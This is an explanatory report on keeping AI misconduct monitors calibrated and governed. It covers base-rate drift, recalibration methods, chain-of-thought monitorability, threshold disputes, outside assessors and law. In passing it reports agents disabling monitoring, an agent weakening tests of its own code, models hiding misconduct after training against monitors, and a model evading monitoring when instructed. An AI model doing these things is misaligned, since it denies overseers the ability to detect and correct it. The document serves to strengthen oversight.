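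The number of flags can't show which of these has happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra's misconduct is generally harder to detect from its reasoning. Other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved, but the flags alone can't show by how much. If the monitor's recall had been 80% for Sol and 60% for Astra, half as many correct flags would mean that misconduct had fallen by only a third.

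To find the cause, the monitor's owner can regularly rescore a fixed set of old labelled transcripts. If the scores move more than they normally do between runs, the monitor has changed. If they don't, the owner can have the old and new agents do the same tasks and compare how well the monitor catches each one's misconduct. Comparing scores separately for each workload can reveal whether new tasks or tools are responsible.

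### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate is the easiest kind of drift to correct, because it doesn't require retraining the monitor or fitting a new curve. Suppose a monitor was calibrated on data where 10% of transcripts were bad, and it gives a transcript a 50% chance of being bad. As in the earlier calibration example, the correction uses odds. The base rate gives odds of 1:9 and the monitor's score gives odds of 1:1, so the score raised the odds by a factor of 9. If only 0.1% of the new traffic is bad, the same factor raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%.

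In general, if the base rate changes from *b* to *b′*, a score of *p* becomes

*p′* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*), where *k* = [*b′* / (1 − *b′*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

The correction does not change how transcripts are ranked. A team that always reads the 800 highest-scoring transcripts would read the same 800, but a team with a fixed threshold needs to move it. In the earlier example, a review was justified at any probability above 0.1%. In the new traffic, a transcript needs an uncorrected score of at least 10% to reach that probability.

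The formula assumes that bad transcripts still look like the old bad ones and harmless transcripts like the old harmless ones. This assumption often fails when improvements in the agents lower the base rate. The earlier monitor catches 95% of exposed passwords but only 40% of sabotage, so its recall is 84% when passwords make up four-fifths of the bad cases. If a new agent stops exposing passwords but commits as much sabotage as before, the base rate falls by 80% and recall falls to 40%. The correction would lower every score, even though the monitor already scored most of the remaining bad transcripts too low.

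People also have to estimate the new base rate, which takes many labels when misconduct is rare. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain about ten bad ones at a base rate of 0.1%. But if reviewers found ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected probabilities could be off by a factor of about two.

### Fitting a new calibration curve

When people don't know how the scores have gone wrong, they can start with a reliability diagram. They group labelled transcripts by score, then plot each group's average score against the share of its transcripts that are actually bad. If the monitor is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The figures below are invented.

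| Score band | Transcripts labelled | Average score | Truly bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 300 | 0.30 | 14 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 62 | 21% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 0.90 | 150 | 50% |

Every point lies below the diagonal, so the scores are too high. But the share of bad transcripts rises steadily with the score, so the ranking is still useful. In every band, the true odds are between a ninth and an eighth of the stated odds, which is the pattern a lower base rate would produce. If the top band had contained a smaller share of bad transcripts than the one below it, a change in the base rate couldn't have been the whole explanation.

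Platt scaling, which earlier corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence, fits a smooth curve through such data. A common version is

ln[*p′* / (1 − *p′*)] = *A* + *B* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

*A* raises or lowers all the scores, and *B* makes them more or less extreme. Setting *B* to 1 gives the base-rate correction, and the table gives an *A* of about −2.2. With *A* at 0 and *B* at 0.5, a score of 99% becomes 91% and a score of 1% becomes 9%. This suits a monitor that is overconfident at both ends.

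Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the transcripts by score, and where a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of bad transcripts than the group below, it merges the two and gives both their average. If two groups are the same size, and 8% of the lower-scoring group is bad but only 6% of the higher-scoring one, both get 7%. This flexibility helps when a monitor is accurate at low scores and badly wrong at high ones, but it also makes the method more likely to fit chance variation.

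Platt scaling needs fewer labels than isotonic regression because it estimates only two numbers. A few dozen bad transcripts and at least as many harmless ones can be enough if they cover the range of scores. Isotonic regression usually needs hundreds of bad transcripts. With too few, it can give all low-scoring transcripts a zero probability of being bad just because the sample contained no bad ones among them. Both methods need labels from above and below the threshold. If people sampled some score bands more heavily than others, the labels need to be weighted to match each band's real share of traffic.

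### Keeping a threshold when the monitor changes

Replacing a monitor can change which transcripts are flagged even if the threshold stays the same. Apollo Research's transcript of the unauthorised production run has a reference severity of 8, but monitors gave it scores ranging from 2 to 7. With a threshold of 7, a team that upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave it a 7, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave it a 6, would lose the alert, although Apollo found the newer model to be the better judge overall. Lowering the threshold to 5 would restore the alert. But with GPT-5.4, the same threshold would also flag the website token that was public by design, which has a reference severity of 2.

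It therefore makes sense to approve a monitor and its threshold together. Before switching monitors, the owner can run both on the same labelled transcripts and set the new threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same. Matching the number of flags isn't enough, because two monitors can each flag 3% of traffic but flag quite different transcripts. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there may be no equivalent threshold, since lowering it from 7 to 6 could double the review queue. Averaging several models' scores produces fractions, which allow finer adjustments.

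A monitor can rank transcripts well and still give scores that are too inaccurate for a fixed threshold. When Apollo compared monitors' scores with the reference severity, even the best group of three models was off by 0.82 points on average, which matters for transcripts near the threshold. A single model's average error differed by up to 0.9 points between types of failure. Unauthorised deletions were the easiest for most models to score, and ignored instructions were the hardest. Where there are enough labels, each type of failure should have its own calibration.

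### When recalibration is not enough

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can separate transcripts that the monitor scores alike. If sabotage and harmless work both score 0.01, either method will give them the same probability, and a threshold low enough to catch the sabotage would flag the harmless work too. People can check for this problem by measuring the AUC on each kind of misconduct. If it is close to 0.5, the monitor needs different instructions, better evidence, more training or a different model.

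New instructions may be enough when a monitor detects a problem but misjudges its importance. Apollo found that Claude models often identified violations but scored them low when the work looked local or internal. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes passed an action because nobody had explicitly prohibited it. A clearer scoring guide could require a score of at least 7 for any unauthorised change to production data, even if the change succeeded. The owner would still have to test the new guide, because it might also raise the scores of permitted changes.

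More training may help when the monitor doesn't recognise a kind of misconduct at all, but Yang and colleagues' experiment showed that training on one kind doesn't necessarily help with another. If the transcript contains no sign of the misconduct, neither training nor new instructions can help, and the monitor needs another source of evidence, such as a network log.

### When an agent's reasoning becomes less informative

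Many monitors rely on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much monitors can learn from this reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability therefore depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

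Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the task and check whether the monitor can detect its influence. Suppose a model picks a particular answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%, so the monitor should detect its influence at least that often.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions. If a model correctly solves a physics problem that requires one of three known methods, the monitor should find signs of one of them in its reasoning.
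- Outcome tests use results that reveal what the agent did. If an agent passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

For most of these tests, the researchers multiply recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. Unlike precision, this product doesn't depend on how often each agent misbehaves, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. It is less useful for setting thresholds, because if the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the product falls by less than 1%, but reviewers get ten times as many false alarms.

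In the 2025 research, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the agent's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Monitorability also fell in most comparisons when the monitor could read both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's production monitors do. It rose when the monitor saw only the actions, but that isn't entirely reassuring, because in one test the monitor did better partly because Astra was less skilful than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding what it had done.

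These tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, while the 2025 paper used GPT-5 Thinking, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The comparison between Astra and Sol is fairer because both had the same monitor. Even so, Sol may have been better at reading its own reasoning than Astra's. Guan and colleagues warned that similarities between an agent and its monitor could inflate results.

OpenAI's analysis suggests that the decline has several causes, which call for different responses:

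- Astra often writes very little reasoning, or none. The difference from Sol mostly disappears when their reasoning is equally long, so having the agent reason for longer may help. Recalibrating the monitor won't recover reasoning that isn't there.
- On some coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol openly described it as getting around a restriction. The monitor's threshold for calling something misconduct accounted for most of the difference here, so new instructions or a new threshold may help.
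- In two sets of tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length. An outside influence changed its answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible independent justification. The monitor probably needs other evidence in such cases.

The model's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's architecture leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language, which makes the model harder for people to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information, which had first reported on the architecture, of causing undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater ability to control what its reasoning reveals, but it is still investigating the cause. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. The tests don't show how often it would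 try in ordinary use.

An apparent decline can also come from the measurement. In OpenAI's 2025 data, a test of whether monitors could detect deliberate underperformance seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) traced the fall to noise. The model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor mostly had to explain ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect exists and the other 40% to measure how well the monitor detects it. With this rule, too few valid cases remained late in the run to report a result.

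The same thing can happen to any monitor when the agents it monitors improve, because a test may then produce too few bad transcripts to measure recall reliably. The owner needs more bad transcripts before deciding that the monitor has got worse.

### Scheduled reviews and event triggers

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) suggests recalibrating monitors monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to safety filters or a significant shift in the data. It cites no evidence for those intervals, and it lists as an open problem how to keep detection systems current as models and threats change. Its advice to monitor riskier systems more often and in more detail draws partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

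A scheduled review can find gradual drift that nobody has noticed, but it can be slow. If drift is equally likely to start at any time, a quarterly review finds it after an average of six and a half weeks, and a monthly one after about two. Event triggers are faster, but they depend on somebody recognising the event. An organisation can use both, and start a review whenever:

- the monitored agent or the monitor gets a new model, new instructions or different inputs
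- an agent gets a new tool or permission
- the monitor misses an incident that a person or another system finds
- the distribution of scores shifts suddenly in any workload
- an audit result falls outside its limit

When an agent is updated, its monitor should be reviewed before the agent gets wide access. When OpenAI began using Astra internally as a coding agent, it restricted the deployment for a period. Such a period also lets people label some of the new agent's transcripts while the agent can do less harm.

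Missed incidents should be a separate trigger for recalibration because people often find problems that automated systems don't. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operational faults, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much agent misconduct monitors miss.

Audit limits must allow for chance. Sidhu and colleagues recommend documenting the acceptable range for both false alarms and misses in advance. Suppose a monthly audit finds three misses on average, and seven or more trigger a review. Chance alone would trigger a review about 3% of the time, or roughly once every two and a half years. But if the monitor's misses doubled, a single audit would reach the limit only 39% of the time. If the team also held a review whenever a three-month total reached 15 misses, the three-month check would detect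 a doubling 79% of the time, with a similar rate of false triggers.

A trigger also needs a specific value. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour generalises. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders couldn't use the card to tell whether a later model had crossed it.

### Testing and releasing the change

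A recalibration can introduce new errors, so it needs testing like any other change to the monitor. It takes seven steps:

1. Collect fresh labels. People label a random sample of current traffic, with extra cases from the agents, tasks or score bands where they suspect drift. They set some of the labels aside for testing the new curve.
2. Propose one change. The owner states the suspected cause, the new setting and its expected effect on recall and false alarms. If the owner changes the model, instructions and threshold together, nobody can tell which of them helped.
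3. Run both versions side by side. The new version scores live traffic while the old one continues to handle alerts. People then label the transcripts on which the two disagree, without knowing which version flagged them.
4. Run the sealed test. The validator tests the finished version on cases that its builders haven't seen and reports the results for each kind of misconduct.
5. Get a person's approval. The approver sees what the new version would miss as well as how many false alarms it would remove.
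6. Release and log the change. The log records the old and new versions, the evidence, the approver and the exact time of the switch. Analysts need that time because scores from before and after it may not be comparable.
7. Be ready to roll back. The owner decides in advance which results would cancel the release, and keeps the old version ready to run. After a rollback, that version rescores the transcripts that the faulty one handled.

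The side-by-side run can be inconclusive even with a lot of traffic. Suppose the old version flags 800 transcripts, the new one flags 780, and both flag 600 of the same transcripts. People have to label the 200 that only the old version flagged and the 180 that only the new one did, which takes about 19 hours at three minutes each. If they find five bad transcripts in the first group and nine in the second, the new version looks better. But a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time if the versions were equally good, so the team needs a longer run. The comparison also gives no information about bad transcripts that both versions miss.

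Rolling back a threshold or calibration curve takes minutes if the old settings are on file, but rolling back the model behind the monitor may be impossible if its provider has withdrawn it. An organisation that relies on another company's model should therefore have a tested substitute, with its own threshold, before the provider withdraws the old one.

### How recalibration can make a monitor worse

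The most convenient labels come from flagged cases, because people have already reviewed them. Suppose agents produce 100 sabotage transcripts and the monitor flags 40, which reviewers confirm. If the team trains the next version on these labels and treats all unflagged transcripts as harmless, it will mislabel the other 60 sabotage transcripts. The new version may then flag even less sabotage, which would make the next round of training data worse. The team should treat unreviewed transcripts as unlabelled, and add a random sample of unflagged transcripts that people have reviewed to the training data.

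Repeatedly raising the threshold to shorten the queue is also dangerous, because small losses in recall add up. If recall starts at 90% and each quarterly change cuts it by 3% of its current value, it falls to about 71% after two years, though each new version would look almost as good as the last. Approvers therefore need to compare each version with a fixed minimum as well as with the version it replaces. Sidhu and colleagues add that rules for suppressing alerts must be open to audit and must never hide severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly.

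A year without alerts is weak evidence that a rule meant for rare events is useless. If the event happens once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that a given year will pass without one. A rule that raises no alerts also takes up no reviewer time. Before deleting it, the owner should check with seeded cases that it still works and that another rule would catch the same conduct.

The most serious hazard is training the agents to avoid the monitor's flags. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model lost reward during training whenever its reasoning triggered a monitor. The model cheated on coding tasks less often than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor detected almost none of the cheating that remained. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the actions might have caught more.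 OpenAI recommends against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

Narrow pressure may be harder to notice. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for generally uninformative reasoning, monitorability clearly dropped in their tests. When they penalised it for mentioning three specific topics, monitorability declined in only one of 13 tests. Choosing the training run with the fewest flags could have a weaker version of the same effect, because it favours agents whose misconduct the monitor misses as well as agents that behave better. Monitorability can also fall without such training. Astra's fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning.

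Rescoring old transcripts can't reveal this damage, because the agent wrote them before it learned to hide its intentions. The monitor would perform as well on them as ever, and the live queue would shrink as if the agent had improved. To detect the problem, people need new transcripts from the retrained agent, labeled using test results, system logs and other evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

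## Who sets, checks and can overrule the monitor

The people who build a monitor know it best, but they also have reasons to want it to look accurate and to keep the review queue short. An organisation therefore needs other people to test the monitor, approve its settings and act on its alerts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight has to be set up deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them and giving them a place in the organisation. They also warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control. For example, a night-shift reviewer might see an agent copying passwords but be unable to pause it or reach anyone who can.

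One workable division has six roles:

| Role | Evidence it needs | Decisions it can make | Conflict of interest to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor owner | Development cases, scores, flag counts and running costs | Builds the monitor and proposes changes | Targets that reward a small number of alerts |
| Validator | Sealed test cases, audit samples, server records and the monitor's full settings | Reports error rates and holds up a release until the approver answers its objections | Reporting to the monitor owner, or having helped to build the monitor |
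| Case reviewer | Transcripts and logs | Closes a case or escalates it | Reviewing agents that work for the reviewer's own team |
| Approver of parameters | The owner's reasons, the validator's results and the review budget | Accepts or rejects a change, or accepts it for a limited time | A bonus or deadline that depends on releasing the agents |
| Incident responder | Live alerts, network logs and the agent's permissions | Pauses agents, changes passwords and temporarily tightens the monitor | Needing permission from a manager whose project a pause would delay |
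| Outside assessor | Everything the validator sees, plus past decisions and interviews with staff | Publishes findings and reports to the board | Other business with the company, or payment that depends on the findings |

A case reviewer can overrule the monitor's verdict on one transcript but can't change the monitor's threshold. The approver can overrule the monitor owner on the threshold, and a committee of the board can overrule the approver. It makes sense to let more people tighten a monitor than loosen it. If an incident responder lowers a threshold overnight, the likely result is some unnecessary review. Raising it can hide misconduct, so that decision should wait for the approver.

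A company with 30 employees can't fill six separate posts. One person could reasonably review cases and respond to incidents, but the monitor owner shouldn't also be the validator or the approver. If nobody else in the company knows enough to validate the monitor, the company can hire an outside validator.

### A disputed threshold change

In the earlier example, reviewers have 40 hours a week, and the monitor flags 800 transcripts a week at a threshold of 0.006. Suppose a reviewer leaves, and only 20 hours a week remain. The monitor owner proposes a threshold of 0.029, which would cut the queue to 200 flags and 10 hours of work, leaving time for busy weeks. She points out that precision would rise from about 5% to 15%, and that alerts are already waiting several days.

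The validator tests both thresholds on the sealed cases. Overall recall falls from 75% to 61%, as the owner expected, but the proportional drop is much larger for sabotage. Of 200 sabotage transcripts, the monitor catches 70 (35%) at the old threshold and only 18 (9%) at the new one. The validator objects to the new threshold in writing.

Of the three, only the case reviewers know what the flags between the two thresholds are like. There are 600 of these flags a week, and about seven are bad. The reviewers' account is useful evidence, but they shouldn't make the decision, because the change would cut their own workload by three-quarters.

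With the review costs and losses assumed earlier, reading those 600 flags costs $3,000 a week and prevents about $35,000 of losses, so the approver rejects the new threshold. Reviewers still lack the time to clear the backlog, so he asks the owner for an alternative. She suggests a second automated review of the flags between 0.006 and 0.029. If it removes 85% of the false alarms there and keeps 95% of the bad transcripts, people will have about 296 flags to read, which takes 15 hours, and overall recall will be about 74%.

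Those two rates come from the owner's tests, so the validator checks the second one. The sealed set has 52 sabotage transcripts that score between the thresholds, and the new filter keeps 49 of them (94%), though the true rate could be as low as 84%. The approver accepts the filter for 30 days and records the objection to the original proposal, the expected misses and the end date. If he had sided with the owner, the validator could have taken the objection to the board committee.

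Two weeks later, an employee notices that an agent has been weakening the tests that check its own code. The incident responder pauses the agent and finds that the monitor flagged it but the filter dropped the flag. Nothing in the sealed set resembled this case. She switches the filter off for coding agents, which she can do without asking the approver because it only adds cases for people to read. With 20 hours of review available, the queue will soon overflow, so her change expires after 72 hours and the approver must then decide what to do.

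An outside assessor arriving six months later can read the proposal, the objection, the test results and the responder's override. They can check whether the filter's real error rates matched the recorded ones and whether the trial ended when it should have. The assessor shouldn't choose the next threshold, because a later assessment would then cover their own decision.

### How banks challenge their models

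Banks use statistical models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and their regulators have published guidance on managing the risk of errors in these models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced the best-known document, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis, from a model's development through to its use, by objective experts who assess its risks and bring about changes.

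People need expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to do this. In the threshold dispute, the validator needed expertise to notice that recall had fallen mainly for sabotage. A validator who reported to the monitor owner might have kept quiet about it. If the validator had lacked standing, the owner could have changed the threshold without anyone reading the objection.

The guidance gives banks flexibility in how they arrange this. It says the quality of a validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure, so a separate validation department that approves everything would not be enough. It still asks banks to define who is responsible for each activity and to deal with conflicts of interest between developers and validators. Internal auditors check whether this process works but do not repeat the validation.

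Several other parts of the guidance suit AI monitors:

- Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and restricts its use or watches it more closely. A company that needs a new monitor straight after an incident could do the same.
- A bank that buys a model is still expected to validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code or data. This applies equally to a monitor built on another company's language model.
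- Banks consider the risk of all their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Monitors from one model family can share blind spots in the same way.

These are recommendations. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from them, although they can act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to monitor its AI agents must therefore work out its own controls for both. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin announcing the change, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

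The comparison between credit models and AI monitors is weakest on outcomes. A bank can easily see which borrowers stopped paying and compare that with its predictions. An agent's sabotage may never be discovered, so the monitor's owner needs audits to find out what the monitor missed. Models that look for money laundering are a closer match because they also search for rare conduct that people try to hide.

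The validator of an AI monitor has to check the monitor's integrity as well as its predictions, because coding agents may be able to edit the software that monitors them. Two coding agents at OpenAI disabled monitoring during routine work. Borrowers can lie on a form, but they don't normally have access to the software that scores it. AI monitors also need a different validation schedule from credit-scoring models, because a new agent model can make last month's validation out of date overnight.

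A bank also has government supervisors who can examine it and take action. Most AI developers have no equivalent supervisor for their monitors, so an approver who ignores a validator may answer to no one above the company's board. The developer also bears only part of the loss if its agents damage other companies' systems, which gives it less reason to pay for good monitoring than society would want.

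### Safety duties with no publicly named owner

The Oxford and SaferAI analysis mentioned earlier, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), looked for gaps in who is responsible for what. It combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, model documentation and regulations into a description of one generic developer. It then examined who carries out each of that developer's controls, what that person or team is responsible for, and how they find out whether the control worked. The analysis identified about 50 gaps and questions of consistency.

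The public documents describe monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail, but are much vaguer about who governs them. Four duties had no named person or team:

- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The researchers also found that the documents explain how sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated security tests enforce rules, but not who writes the rules. A code reviewer can judge whether a new exemption is reasonable without noticing how many have already been granted. The documents also name a role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit has finished, but none that can withdraw it. This arrangement is backwards if controls should be easier to tighten than to loosen.

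The same safety team and managers may set the rules for developers, agents, code review and monitoring. If they are under pressure to work faster, they may loosen all four a little at a time, for reasons that look sensible in each case. Safeguards that were supposed to back each other up would then weaken together. This is a reason for one person to review all the exemptions and threshold changes together, in addition to the individual approvals.

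This doesn't show that companies fail to carry out these duties. Carlucci and colleagues stress that owners may exist inside the companies, and that they didn't model any particular company. They had no operational data, and other analysts could have drawn the system differently. They used language models to suggest some of the possible failures and don't estimate how likely any of them is. The lack of named owners matters most for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because California law requires both and outsiders should be able to check who is responsible.

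The researchers recommend two levels of disclosure. Companies would publish aggregate or redacted figures and give a designated auditor the full data in confidence. Useful data would include coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exemptions. A safety framework published once a year can state that a threshold exists, but readers need figures collected over time to see that it has gradually risen.

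### METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring shows that outsiders can learn a lot from inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, and both had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that stayed on the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

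This access let the researchers examine things outsiders can't normally see, including the share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring. The vulnerabilities they found would probably have been much harder to find from published documents. But two people working for three weeks can't establish that a system has no other flaws. In a similar exercise earlier in the year, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and also found new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026).

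OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood Research had agreed to this and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently reveal what kind of information the company had removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, and both organisations expect later evaluations to be more open.

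A private report lets a company fix vulnerabilities before the technical details can help attackers. But METR and Redwood Research have not verified OpenAI's fixes, so the public has only the company's word that they work. The simplest improvement would be for the company and its assessors to agree before an assessment that the assessors will later test the fixes and publish how many worked.

### Paying outside assessors

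Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies for longer, as "embedded evaluators". Anthropic's first is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. They can watch models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic expects to work with several evaluators and hasn't settled the details.

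Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justifies this by the urgency of the work, and thinks governments or a shared fund should eventually pay for it. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that AI companies shouldn't own or govern an independent evaluator, its pay shouldn't depend on its findings, and it should have no other significant business with those companies.

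Accenture may not meet the last condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A critical report could endanger a commercial relationship worth far more than the evaluation, though this doesn't show that Accenture's findings will be biased. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having evaluators without such ties repeat some of the work.

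METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and is discussing taking part in embedded evaluation at Anthropic at its own expense. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties can influence an assessor just as money can, so assessors should disclose both. It would also help if assessors with different backers examined the same monitor.

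*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the documents that developers publish with their models, and found that the developers had carried out 68% themselves. Some third-party evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate, and a small group of funders provided much of the support. These figures cover AI evaluations in general, so they don't show how often an independent party checks a monitor.

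Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. It uses the collapse of the energy company Enron to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. A common fund would prevent any one company from punishing an assessor by cancelling its fee. The company could still refuse access next time, so the fund would also need rules that give assessors a right of access.

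### Confidentiality and control over findings

AI companies have a serious argument for some control over what evaluators publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies worry evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors. Possible precautions include having employees observe the evaluators and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Security is a further argument in the case of monitors, since a detailed account of their blind spots could help an attacker or appear in a future model's training data.

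Critics reply that the information companies want to protect is often what people need to judge the risk. Companies also control evaluators' access, so an evaluator may soften its findings without being asked. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for this. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually had. But they also acknowledge that they didn't want to deter companies from inviting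 evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly changed their positions on publication. Both were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks, although both had publicly supported evaluators' independence in September. Anthropic now says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval of whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. That would improve on the July pilot.

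A reasonable compromise is to keep the details of a monitor's weaknesses secret but publish how serious they are. An assessor could report the monitor's coverage, its recall for each kind of misconduct and the number of serious problems still open, without explaining how to exploit any of them. If the company removes something from the report, the report should disclose the removal and whether the missing part would change the conclusion. An independent third party could settle disputes about what needs to stay secret.

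Assessors also need employees to speak to them freely. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by stating in writing what staff may tell an assessor and giving them a channel that their managers don't control.

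### What the law requires of the monitor

Laws on AI mostly regulate the system that a monitor watches and contain little about how accurate the monitor must be. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. An automated monitor can help them but can't replace them, and the article sets no maximum miss rate for it. Article 72 requires "post-market monitoring", which means that providers must keep collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. If a provider relies on an AI monitor for that data, the data will leave out whatever the monitor misses.

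The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent inside an AI company would often meet neither condition. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which could include weak monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor fit for agents, and for monitors that need frequent recalibration.

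California's SB 53 is more relevant because it covers AI companies' internal use of their own models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It doesn't set a minimum recall or coverage for monitors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, they will learn little about its monitors unless the framework includes specific commitments about them.

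The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains the most direct statement about monitoring, but it has no legal force. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. These correspond fairly well to the monitor owner, the validator, the outside assessor and the people who can overrule the approver. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a monitor, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together.

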